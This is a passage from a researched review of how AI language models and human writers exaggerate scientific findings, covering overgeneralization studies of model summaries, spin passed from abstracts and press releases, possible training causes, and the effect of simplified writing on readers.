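| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

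LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o clearly favored broad claims. Claude 3.5 and ChatGPT-4.5 changed conclusions in both directions at fairly similar rates, which looks more like loose paraphrasing than a bias. The percentages in the last column are rough because each is based on only 20 abstracts. Claude 2's changes were also balanced across all 200 abstracts. It broadened 11% of the restricted conclusions and narrowed 12% of the generalized ones, while GPT-4 Turbo broadened 45% and narrowed 7%.

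The most common change turned a statement about a limited group into a generic one. Recommendations, which could do the most direct harm, were much rarer. In Peters and Chin-Yee's separate counts for the four older models, each model given the simple prompt added a recommendation to between three and six of its 200 summaries and removed recommendations slightly more often. The increase in these models was therefore in sweeping descriptions rather than advice.

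### The comparison with expert summaries

Specialists write short summaries of new medical research for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. Peters and Chin-Yee collected its summaries of the 100 full articles and had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize the same articles. They adjusted the simple prompt so that the models also wrote a title, as the specialists do.

The specialists' summaries were not significantly more likely to have generalized conclusions than the articles were. The models' summaries were, and compared with the specialists' summaries their odds ratio was 4.85. This is an average over very different results:

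| Model | Odds ratio compared with the specialists |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, developer access | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT website (three tests) | 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 29 |

Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, so the average mostly reflects an old model. An average of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek alone would be much higher. Including Claude might lower the average, but none of the six sets came from a Claude or LLaMA model.

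The specialists are also a demanding comparison group. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that people who write for doctors may be more careful than press officers or marketing staff, who have more reason to hype a finding. The comparison therefore shows that these models broadened claims more than medical experts did, but not whether they did so more than a typical news story does.

### Possible explanations

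Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that newer models may exaggerate more because developers train them to be helpful using ratings from people, who may favor confident, broad answers and mark down precise but complicated ones. To support this, they cite earlier studies in which preference training made models express unwarranted confidence or hedge less.

They also suggest catastrophic forgetting, in which training a model on something new damages a skill it already had. A model might at first be good at keeping details such as "in this trial" or "through 26 weeks", then get worse at it when its developers train it to chat. They consider the two explanations related because both concern what happens when developers adapt a model after pretraining.

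Peters and Chin-Yee try to explain why ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. OpenAI had released it as a "research preview", and they reason that if optimization for helpfulness causes overgeneralization, a model still in development should show less of it. The result fits, but it is weak evidence. "Research preview" describes how a company releases a model, not how much preference training the model has had. ChatGPT-4.5 could already hold a conversation and follow instructions, so it was far from an untrained base model. With only one such model, the result could also be due to any other difference between it and ChatGPT-4o.

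The Claude results also don't fit a simple version of the helpfulness explanation. Anthropic trains its models on human preferences too, yet the Claude models had some of the lowest scores. If preference training causes overgeneralization, the effect must depend on what the raters reward or on what else the company does.

The study tested none of these explanations. It compared finished products, which differ in their data, size and every stage of training. A direct test would take one model and have it summarize the same abstracts after each stage. If overgeneralization jumped after preference training, that would support the helpfulness explanation. If it also grew after training on unrelated tasks such as math, forgetting would be more plausible. Such a test is feasible, since researchers have already used Olmo 3 this way to trace a model's tendency to give in to users.

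The follow-up study by Peters and colleagues offers a hint at most. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated generic conclusions as more credible than laypeople did, and more worth reading about, sharing or using. Peters and colleagues argue that this helps narrow down the explanations because it suggests that models associate generic wording with stronger evidence. But the gap between the models' and laypeople's credibility ratings was about as large for past-tense claims. The models seem to have rated research claims as credible however they were worded, which doesn't explain why a model would change a past-tense claim into a generic.

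### The case for counting every broader claim as an error

Peters and Chin-Yee count a claim broader than the paper's as an error even if it is true, partly because the scientists may have had a reason to limit their conclusion. Someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that the model has broadened it. A doctor might then give a treatment to patients quite unlike those in the trial.

They add that an abstract is already a summary by the people who know the study best, so a model has little reason to change its claims when condensing it further. Grawitch replied that abstracts are unusually cautious. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield reports some evidence against this. He had an OpenAI model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences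 and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. If that holds for the medical journals in the overgeneralization study, the abstracts were a lenient baseline for judging summaries, because they may already have contained the strongest version of each claim.

The standard is still very strict about wording. In the follow-up study, most people, including most experts, preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and experts were about as likely as laypeople to choose it. A summary worded that way would count as generalized despite its hedge, so the model would be marked wrong if the abstract had used the past tense.

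### How the university and the press reported the study

The study's most striking number, 39, was the odds ratio for LLaMA 3.3 compared with the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee wrote that the tendency to overgeneralize had increased to "39 times", and Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025) repeated this as an increase in likelihood. But 89% of the model's summaries had generalized conclusions, compared with 20% of the abstracts, which is about 4.5 times as many. A share of 20% can't become 39 times larger, since even a fivefold increase would bring it to 100%. The "nine times" figure for ChatGPT-4o has the same problem, because the percentages were 65% and 20%.

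Happy Mag's *AI chatbots are getting worse at summarising scientific studies* went further and changed what the numbers compare. It reported that LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized "36 times more often than earlier versions", and that ChatGPT-4o was nine times more likely to skip key details "than its predecessor". In the study, both ratios compared models with abstracts, and the first was 39, not 36. LLaMA 3.3 wrote about 1.7 times as many generalized summaries as LLaMA 2.

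Accounts of the study also changed the meaning of another number, 73%. It was the excess, in percentage points, for LLaMA 3.3, the worst model, with a prompt that asked for accuracy, which tended to make the results worse. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in "up to 73 per cent of the cases". Happy Mag dropped the "up to" and reported that 73% of summaries contained inaccuracies or critical omissions. Dolan (2025), in *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies*, wrote that summaries from newer models were "up to 73% more likely" to include overgeneralizations. This understated the result, because a 73% increase from 20% would give about 35%, and the true figure was 93%.

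The word "inaccurate" matters more than the arithmetic. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were warranted, so they could not know how many were false. The university gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective". The second sentence is broader, but it may be true of a well-tested treatment. The paper adds to the confusion by describing its results in terms of "generalization accuracy" when it measures faithfulness.

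Several outlets also misreported which summaries were compared with those of human experts. Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, a notice for journalists, reported the nearly fivefold difference as a finding from all 4,900 summaries, when it came from the 600 summaries of full articles. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* did the same and included Llama among the models compared. It also reported that language models are becoming "less 'intelligent'" with each new version, but the study didn't measure intelligence, and ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o.

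Some of the coverage was careful. Dolan explained that the study used few prompts, focused on medicine and compared the models with experts who write for other experts.

### Tests of later models

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with the leading models of 2026. In a small attempt, Grawitch used the study's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarize the paper by Peters and Chin-Yee. The models did not reliably overgeneralize, but he calls this only an anecdote. A test on one paper is too small to establish a rate, and this paper may be an unusual one to summarize because it repeatedly warns against overgeneralizing.

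The best recent evidence comes from a harder task, in which systems search for many sources and combine them in a long report. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied such systems in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. For example, a report might present one method as better than another when the cited papers found it better only under certain conditions.

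To measure this, their software first picks out a report's main conclusions. One AI agent searches the cited documents for evidence in favor of each conclusion, while another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The software groups the evidence by topic, and an automated judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading. These are the results for the set of questions that produced the most reports:

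| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

So current systems still overstate research, at least when they combine sources and an automated judge does the scoring. Singha Roy and colleagues did not test older versions, so it is unknown whether current systems overstate more than older ones. Their method also differs from the 2025 study's in nearly every respect. The scoring is based on meaning instead of grammar, and a system can fail by choosing or weighing its sources badly, as well as by rewording them. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

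The companies' ranking on the 2026 task is the reverse of what the 2025 study would suggest. In an article for the public that Stuff (2025) republished, Peters and Chin-Yee recommended models like Claude, which they called "the most accurate LLM in our study". On the 2026 task, both Claude models overstated their evidence about twice as often as the two GPT models. Either the models have changed or being faithful to one abstract is a different skill from being faithful to a set of papers. The 2025 scores are a poor guide to which assistant to use now, until someone tests the new models on the old abstracts.

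## Exaggeration passed on from press releases and papers

A reporter can exaggerate a study just by repeating a press release that already exaggerates it. An assistant could likewise repeat exaggerations from whatever text it reads. Sumner and colleagues studied how much of the exaggeration in health news starts in the press release. They collected 462 releases about health-related research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories from the national press.

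| Type of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated, when the release did | News stories that exaggerated, when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggerated stories therefore followed an exaggerated release. In the analysis of causal claims, 92 stories came from releases that overstated the cause and 169 from releases that did not. At the rates in the table, about 75 of the 92 stories and about 30 of the 169 were overstated. Reporters seem to have added the exaggeration themselves in those 30 or so, but in the other 75 they only had to repeat what the university had sent out. The figures for animal research are the least certain because only 48 of those releases led to any news.

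Like the coffee study, this study is observational, so it can't prove that reporters copied the exaggeration from press releases, though the pattern suggests they did. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge that something in the paper might lead both the press officer and the reporter to exaggerate. For example, the coffee researchers might claim only an association but spend a page on how coffee might protect liver cells. A press officer could read that page and write "Coffee protects the liver," and so could a reporter who never saw the release. A scientist who overstates the result to the press officer may also overstate it to a reporter on the phone.

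Copying is still the more likely explanation. Sumner and colleagues cite other research showing that releases are the main source of science news, and the quotations and study details in their own sample also suggest copying. Reporters seem to copy caveats too. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) combined the university releases with 534 from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. When a release included a caveat about a causal claim, the odds that a story included one were 9.5 times as high. This pattern can't be explained just by some papers being easier to exaggerate, though papers with prominent caveats could produce it without any copying.

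The link between exaggeration in press releases and in news stories has held up best for causal claims. Among the journal releases, 80% of stories overstated causal claims when the release did and 26% when it did not. When Bratton and colleagues repeated the university study with releases from 2014 and 2015, the figures were 82% and 16%. The link also held for animal research, where the figures were 72% and 9%, but it disappeared for advice. Stories exaggerated advice 49% of the time when the release did and 60% when it did not, perhaps because the scoring rules count sensible additions as exaggeration.

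### What happened when releases improved

If reporters copy releases, more careful releases should lead to more careful news. The 2014 paper attracted a lot of attention from press officers, so the researchers could check this. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared releases from the first half of 2014, before the earlier paper came out, with releases from the first half of 2015. They came from the same 20 universities and from the *BMJ*, which had published the 2014 paper. This time the researchers counted only "can cause" and flat causal claims as overstatements, and left out any study whose paper already made such a claim.

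The share of releases that overstated the cause fell from 28% to 13%. The share of news stories that did so fell from 30% to 20%, a drop small enough to be chance. That may seem like bad news for the copying explanation, but Bratton and colleagues show that it is about what copying predicts. Suppose 70% of stories overstate the cause when the release does, and 15% do when it doesn't. The expected share of overstated stories is then

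- 2014: 0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72% ≈ 30%
- 2015: 0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87% ≈ 22%

Halving the rate of exaggeration in press releases removes only about a quarter of the exaggerated news stories, and the sample of 322 stories was too small to reliably detect a change of that size.

The study cannot show that the 2014 paper caused the improvement. The rate in 2011 was 19% under a similar definition, so 2014 may just have been an unusually bad period. Bratton and colleagues also mention staff turnover in press offices and other criticism of health news around that time.

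They mention only in passing what may be their most important number for AI assistants. An estimated 40% of their 168 papers based on correlational data already made causal claims, and they left those papers out. A reporter or an assistant who copied those papers perfectly would still tell readers that one thing causes another when the study could not show it.

### Spin that starts in the abstract

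Randomized trials can support causal claims, but their authors can still make the results look better than they are, which is called spin. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012), which Sumner and colleagues cite, traced spin from the abstract to the news. The researchers took 70 press releases about trials from EurekAlert!, a website where institutions post science news. They looked for signs of spin, such as an abstract that emphasizes a secondary result and ignores the failure of the main one.

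Spin appeared in the conclusions of 40% of the abstracts and in 47% of the releases. When the abstract had spin, 93% of releases did too, compared with 17% when it did not. After the researchers adjusted for journal and trial size, spin in the abstract was the only factor that predicted spin in the release. It made no difference whether a press officer had written the release.

The news covered 41 of the trials. For 17 of these, the abstract contained spin, and in 16 of the 17 the same spin appeared in both the press release and the news. For the other 24, only three press releases introduced spin, and the news repeated it. In this sample, the scientists' own abstracts were therefore the main source of the spin, but this finding has the same limit as before, because nobody varied the abstracts experimentally.

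Spin also changed what readers concluded. Pairs of assessors who read the full papers considered 54% of the treatments beneficial and 26% a toss-up. Different pairs, who read only the press releases, considered 79% beneficial and 3% a toss-up.

Later research suggests that spin is still common. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites manual checks that found it, depending on the field, in 47% to 71% of abstracts for trials that had failed to confirm their hypothesis. Spin may be even more common in news. *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention Highlighted in Google Health News* found it in 88% of 130 news items, but the researchers did not check whether reporters had added it or taken it from the papers.

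An assistant is particularly vulnerable to spin in abstracts because the abstract may be all it can read. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* points out that paywalls and copyright can keep a model from the full text, where authors state their results more carefully.

### Whether models take spin at face value

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Caught in the Web of Words*. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials in which the main result was not statistically significant but the authors had made the treatment sound good anyway. Earlier researchers had written a second version of each abstract without the spin and replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A".

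One pair of abstracts concerns a drug for advanced breast cancer. The original concludes that treatment A "was at least as effective as comparator B", while the rewritten version concludes that it "was not more effective". Both report the same main result, a difference between the two drugs that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers gave both versions to 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, several Llama models and seven models specialized in medicine. Each model rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin. In an earlier experiment with the same abstracts, clinicians and cancer researchers rated it 0.71 points higher. All 22 models were more affected than these experts.

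The experts seem to have been suspicious of the spin. They rated studies with spin as less rigorous and less important than the same studies without it, even though they were slightly more optimistic about the treatment. The models did not mark down the studies with spin in the same way.

Failure to recognize spin doesn't fully explain this. When Yun and colleagues asked the models whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But even the six models best at detecting spin were generally more affected by it than the experts were when rating a treatment.

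The comparison does not show that models are easier to mislead than reporters or the public, because the experts were trained to read trials. The models also had to answer with a number and no explanation, which left most of them no room to reason about the evidence. The versions without spin sometimes added results that the original authors had left out, so a reader could reasonably rate the two versions a little differently. The newest of these models dates from 2024, and the leading models of 2026 may do better.

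Yun and colleagues also tested whether the models would pass spin on to the public. They had all 22 models explain each abstract in language a fifth grader could understand, then had three of the models rate the treatments from these explanations alone. The three models still rated the treatments as more beneficial when the original abstract had spin, by 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for the medical model OpenBioLLM 70B.

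One pair of explanations by OpenBioLLM shows how this happens. They explain two abstracts of the same trial, one with spin and one without, and each stays close to its abstract. In the trial, a treatment for brain tumors had not helped patients live longer or stay independent. The explanation of the abstract with spin includes this result but ends with the treatment's benefit, a lower risk of the tumors returning. The other explanation also mentions that benefit but ends by saying that the treatment was not better than observation "for most outcomes".

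The gaps were about as large when models rated the explanations as when they rated the abstracts themselves. This is roughly what we would expect if the models passed on the spin without adding much, but Yun and colleagues consider it unclear whether models also amplify it. Only models rated the explanations, and those models were themselves easily swayed by spin.

Instructions helped. The table gives the average gap in the ratings of benefit when the models rated the original abstracts:

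| What the model received | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|
| The abstract and the question | 3.38 |
| Also the model's own earlier verdict on whether the abstract had spin | 2.59 |
| Also the correct answer on whether it had spin | 1.94 |
| A request to check for spin and then rate the treatment | 1.14 |
| Human experts, with no such help | 0.71 |

The prompts that mentioned spin also told the model to be more skeptical of abstracts that contained it, so part of the improvement may come from the model following that instruction. Still, a model has to detect spin before it can give the right abstracts lower ratings.

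The researchers also tried 150 abstracts from other fields, such as emergency medicine and orthopedics, and had GPT-4o write the versions without spin. The average gap was smaller, at 1.99 points, possibly because GPT-4o removed the spin less thoroughly than people had. The effect of spin therefore seems fairly general, but the remedies were less dependable. Giving the models their own verdicts no longer helped with the ratings of benefit, and asking them to check first helped less than before.

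### Copying words and adding claims

Other research suggests that models stay close to their source text. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected more than 35,000 very short summaries that researchers had written of other people's papers, and had five open models summarize the abstracts of those papers. The models reused more of the original wording than the researchers did, with 33% to 40% of the words in their summaries not appearing in the abstract, compared with 46% for the researchers.

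The wording AI assistants borrow can also affect their judgment. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) reports that, in an experiment, five models reviewing scientific papers generally gave higher scores when the text made assertive claims to novelty and lower scores when the claims were cautious, although the effect varied by model.

But a summary can copy most of its words from the source and still misrepresent it. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" or leaving out "in this trial" can make a finding sound more general than it is. Models also add claims that are not in the source. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 trials from a public registry for doctors, patients and insurers. The most common fault in all three models was making claims that the registry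 entry did not support, though some of these may have been errors other than exaggeration.

### Style learned from training text

Models could also have learned to exaggerate from the press releases and health news in their pretraining text. If so, they could exaggerate a study's findings even when its abstract is careful.

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that models learn to broaden claims from the text they train on, much as they pick up gender and racial biases, because the models broadened claims at similar rates when tested again. This shows that the tendency is stable, but a tendency that came from preference training would be stable too.

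In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a large sample of web text for pretraining into 24 formats. Three of these are academic writing, news articles, and news from organizations, which includes press releases. Developers can change the proportions, and Wettig and colleagues show that the best mix depends on the test they want a model to do well on. The best mix had more academic writing and more question-and-answer forums for a test of academic knowledge, and many more tutorials for a test of common sense. A newer model could therefore have been trained on a different share of press releases than an older one, but nobody outside the company would know whether that share had gone up or down.

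The most convincing evidence would come from pretraining two models on the same text, except that one would get no press releases or health news. Researchers would then give both models the same later training and have them summarize the same abstracts. If the model pretrained without press releases and health news broadened fewer claims, that would strongly support the style explanation. Such experiments are possible on a small scale. Wettig and colleagues trained hundreds of tiny models to compare mixes of text, and then larger ones with a billion parameters. But models of that size may be too weak to summarize a medical abstract well, and running the experiment with full-sized models would be expensive.

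An easier test would compare a base model with its finished version. If the exaggeration comes from pretraining, the base model should already exaggerate. Researchers can't simply ask a base model for a summary, but *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes an alternative for news writing. The base model continues the opening of a real article, while the finished model is asked for an article on the same subject that starts with the same words. Researchers could adapt this by giving a base model the same abstract twice, followed once by the heading of a press release and once by the heading of a summary for doctors. A model that had learned the habits of each kind of writing should exaggerate more under the press release heading.

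Nobody seems to have run either test for exaggeration, but some studies come close:

- *Register Always Matters* (2025) describes models pretrained on a single kind of text. The one trained only on news did badly on standard tests of ability, but the researchers did not measure exaggeration.
- *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares a base version of GPT-3.5 with its instruction-tuned version. Tuning changed the style of fiction most and left news and academic writing relatively stable. This suggests that a news style learned in pretraining could survive the later stages, but the study measured general features of style.
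- *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether models get their stylistic habits from their training data or from something else, such as the later stages of training.

The closest thing to a causal test comes from fine-tuning. In *Less is More*, Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026) scored 100,000 real abstracts of biomedical papers by how well each paper supported its abstract. They then trained one version of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write abstracts using the 1,000 best-supported examples, and another using 1,000 chosen at random. On an automatic measure of faithfulness that they had not used to pick the abstracts, the first version scored 0.949 and the second 0.906. A version trained on all 100,000 scored 0.935.

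So a model can learn to be more or less faithful from the examples it imitates. This makes the style explanation more plausible but doesn't establish it. The measure covers every kind of factual error, not just exaggeration, and the model may have become more faithful simply by copying longer passages from the paper. A thousand examples at the end of training may also have a very different effect from a few million press releases scattered through trillions of tokens.

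### Why copying cannot explain the rise

A model that only copies exaggerates no more than its source. Of the medical abstracts that Peters and Chin-Yee used, 20 drew generalized conclusions, so a model that only copied would have written 20 generalized summaries, whether it was released in 2023 or 2025. LLaMA 2 wrote 51 and LLaMA 3.3 wrote 89. For 71 of those 89 summaries, the abstract had no generalized conclusion to copy.

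In the examples that Peters and Chin-Yee print, the models usually exaggerated by rewording the study's finding. Many abstracts begin with background, such as a remark that coffee is good for the liver, and a model could also exaggerate by presenting that as the new finding, but this seems unlikely to have happened in 71 of 80 abstracts.

If more capable models are better at copying, they should move closer to 20 as they improve, so something else must have pushed LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o in the other direction. A style learned from training text could be part of the cause, since a model that is better at imitating human writing might also be better at imitating its exaggeration. But that skill should also help a model tell the style of a medical journal from that of a tabloid, so the style explanation does not clearly predict a rise either.

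Copying could still make exaggeration more common in everyday use, because the amount of exaggeration an assistant copies depends on what it reads. Suppose an assistant copied perfectly and answered questions about the observational studies that Sumner and colleagues collected. If it read the papers, it would never make a stronger causal claim than the scientists had. It would do so 33% of the time if it read the press releases, and 39% of the time if it read the news stories. A new assistant that finds a university's news page through a web search could therefore exaggerate more than an old one that was given only the abstract. A test that gives every model the same abstracts would not detect this difference.

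## The pressure to be easy to read

Reporters and assistants often have to explain a study briefly and in simple words. An editor may allow 150 words, or a user may ask for an explanation a ten-year-old could follow. Scientists usually put the limits of a finding (who was studied, the dose, the duration and any doubt about the result) in subordinate clauses and phrases. These are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them. The dulaglutide abstract gave the dose and the 26-week duration in such phrases, and the model left both out.

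### What each cut does to a claim

A common measure of reading level is the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The formula takes no account of meaning. A writer can lower the grade by cutting an important condition as easily as by cutting padding.

A sentence in the abstract of *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021), a psychology experiment, is a good example. It reports that the results "are consistent with the hypothesis" that "text easiness affects non-experts' judgment of ..." when they already have beliefs about the subject, "but only when these claims are in accordance with their beliefs." So plain writing made claims more convincing, but only to people who were already inclined to agree. The table shows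 what happens as a writer shortens the sentence.

| Version | Change to the claim | Grade level |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | None | 17 |
| Without the opening words about a hypothesis | A hypothesis that fits the results becomes a fact | 14 |
| Also without the condition at the end | The effect now extends to claims that readers reject | 12 |
| Rewritten as "Easy texts change what people believe" | Non-experts become people in general, and a rating made just after reading becomes a change of belief | 4 |

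Dropping the condition distorts the finding most, because the experiment found no effect on claims that readers rejected. But every change lowers the reading grade level, so a program that scored only readability would give each one a better score.

A writer could also reach grade 4 without losing the condition: "Easy texts may sway readers who are not experts. This seems to hold only for claims they already believe." This version has 19 words instead of six. So a writer can keep a finding's limits at a low reading level if there is room to state them in separate sentences. The problem arises when the text must also be very short, or when the writer simplifies a sentence in the quickest way.

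Short hedges can make a sentence score as easier to read. "Coffee protects the liver" scores at about grade 7, and "Coffee may protect the liver" at about grade 5, because "may" has only one syllable, which lowers the average per word. Pressure to be readable should therefore remove conditions and details more often than it removes "may".

### Popular versions of scientific papers

Fahnestock (1986), in *Accommodating Science*, compared papers in the journal *Science* with short articles about the same research in a popular magazine from the same publisher. In one paper, a biologist reported discovering a bee that eats dead animals. He wrote that the bees "appear to" break down the flesh with a secretion, and that their trips to and from a carcass suggested they pass the food to other workers in the nest. The magazine stated both claims as facts. Fahnestock attributes this partly to space,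 since a short article has no room for all the qualifications that experts would demand.

Her main explanation is a change of purpose. A scientific paper argues that a finding is real, while a popular article celebrates it. This explains some of her examples better than a lack of space does, because the magazine used more words than it needed to. A paper on cheetahs called them "invariant" at 47 places in their genes. The magazine wrote that all the cheetahs had "exactly the same form" of every one of 47 enzymes. In the article on bees, the writer added "only" to claim that just one species was unable to carry pollen, which the biologist had not said. A short notice about a possible cancer gene used "may" twice, so there was room for hedges when the writer wanted them.

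Fahnestock also traced the coverage of a 1980 paper in which two psychologists reported that more boys than girls did exceptionally well on a math test. They wrote that they "favor the hypothesis" that boys have superior mathematical ability, and acknowledged that their data fit many other explanations. *Newsweek* quoted this sentence as their conclusion but left out the opening words about a hypothesis, which saved five words and turned the hypothesis into a finding. *Time* reported that males "inherently" have more ability, although the psychologists had suggested a mix of inborn and outside causes. *Time* had to add a word to make that claim, so a need for brevity can't explain it.

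Fahnestock chose these examples to illustrate her argument and didn't count how often each change occurs. The popular articles also differed from the papers in length, readers and purpose all at once.

Scientists' own abstracts are a closer comparison, because the same authors describe the same result at different lengths. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* reports stronger claims in abstracts. Lack of space may be one reason, but authors also use the abstract to attract readers.

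No study appears to have isolated readability as a cause of exaggeration. To do that, researchers would need to have writers summarize the same papers for the same readers, varying only the word limit or the reading level.

### What easy writing does to readers

The psychologist Lisa Scharrer has run several experiments with colleagues on how people respond to easy science texts. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave laypeople scientific arguments that were easier or harder to understand. The easier arguments persuaded people more, and made them more confident in their own evaluation and less inclined to turn to an expert.

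A later study by the same group, *When science becomes too easy*, used real articles. Fradera (2017), in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*, describes how 73 Germans read four articles, each to help them answer a health question they imagined a friend had asked, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Two of the articles came from sources for experts and two from the mainstream press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. People agreed more with the claims in the press articles, felt more confident about them, and were less likely to say they needed to consult an expert. The researchers reprinted the articles unchanged, so the press articles may also have made stronger claims, and the results can't separate the effect of easy writing from that of exaggeration.

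The 2021 experiment did separate them. The participants were 43 students in Germany who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Each read four texts of about 240 words, each naming one major cause of climate change. Two of the causes, such as methane from human activity, fit the students' beliefs, and the other two, such as changes in the sun's activity, did not. The researchers wrote an easy and a difficult text for each claim, which differed only in how much jargon they used to explain the evidence.

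| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | After easy texts | After difficult texts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 4.40 | 3.87 |
| Trust in one's own judgment of the claim | 3.95 | 3.28 |
| Credibility of the author | 4.33 | 3.49 |
| Wish to consult an expert | 4.28 | 4.63 |

The differences came from the claims that the students already believed. For the other claims, easier wording had no clear effect. (The paper's results section describes the finding about experts the wrong way round, but its averages and discussion both show that easy texts reduced the wish to consult one.)

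Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, found a similar effect in animated videos. Their 179 participants considered studies more credible, and felt better able to evaluate them, when a video used a plain-language summary instead of a scientific abstract. A video warning about this bias made no difference.

The evidence on credibility is mixed, though. Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, had 1,467 lay readers rate short research summaries that varied in how easy they were to read and how scientific they sounded. Readers trusted the more scientific style more, but ease made no difference. The study is much larger than the one with 43 students, so it casts doubt on the idea that easy texts generally seem more trustworthy. It doesn't settle whether easy texts make readers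 more confident in their own judgment.

These experiments measure how easy wording affects readers when the claim stays the same, so they can't show that writers exaggerate to be easy to read. They do suggest that an exaggerated claim may cause more harm in an easy text, because some readers will be less inclined to check it with an expert. Laypeople also read scientific conclusions more broadly than experts do, as Peters and colleagues found, so a summary that doesn't say who was studied is more likely to mislead them.

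### What models lose when they simplify

Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025), in *Making Knowledge Accessible*, had two mid-sized open models, Mistral-Small 3 and Qwen 2.5, rewrite biomedical abstracts in plain language. They instructed the models to work sentence by sentence and not to summarize. The table compares the models' versions with those written by human experts.

| Measure | Mistral | Qwen | Human experts |
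|---|---|---|---|
| Length, as a share of the original | 83% | 85% | 109% |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade level | 11.8 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Dale-Chall grade level | 12.3 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity in meaning to the original (maximum 1) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The models shortened the text even though the instructions ruled out summarizing, while the experts made it longer. The two reading levels disagree because Flesch-Kincaid scores text as easier when its sentences are short, as the models' were. Dale-Chall instead uses a list of about 3,000 words that American fourth-graders know, and the experts did much better on it. So the experts seem to have used more familiar words and added explanations, while the models mostly cut text.

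The trimming may have removed some meaning. The more words a model kept, the closer its version tended to be to the original in meaning, with a correlation of 0.6, compared with only 0.2 for the experts. This is weak evidence of exaggeration, because the similarity score reflects every kind of change and would hardly fall if a model dropped a single "may" or "in this trial". Githinji and colleagues did not count such losses.

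In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, simplify summaries of computer science papers. Readers with backgrounds in other sciences then compared each simplified summary with the original. They found the model's version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons, and simpler in 70.

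The readers did not judge accuracy, and most could not have. In one original summary, a program for analyzing sentences scored 86.6% on F1, which combines the share of the program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The model wrote that the program "performed quite well with an accuracy of 86.6%". Accuracy is a different measure, and the original does not praise the result. Someone from another field would probably find the new sentence clearer and miss both changes.

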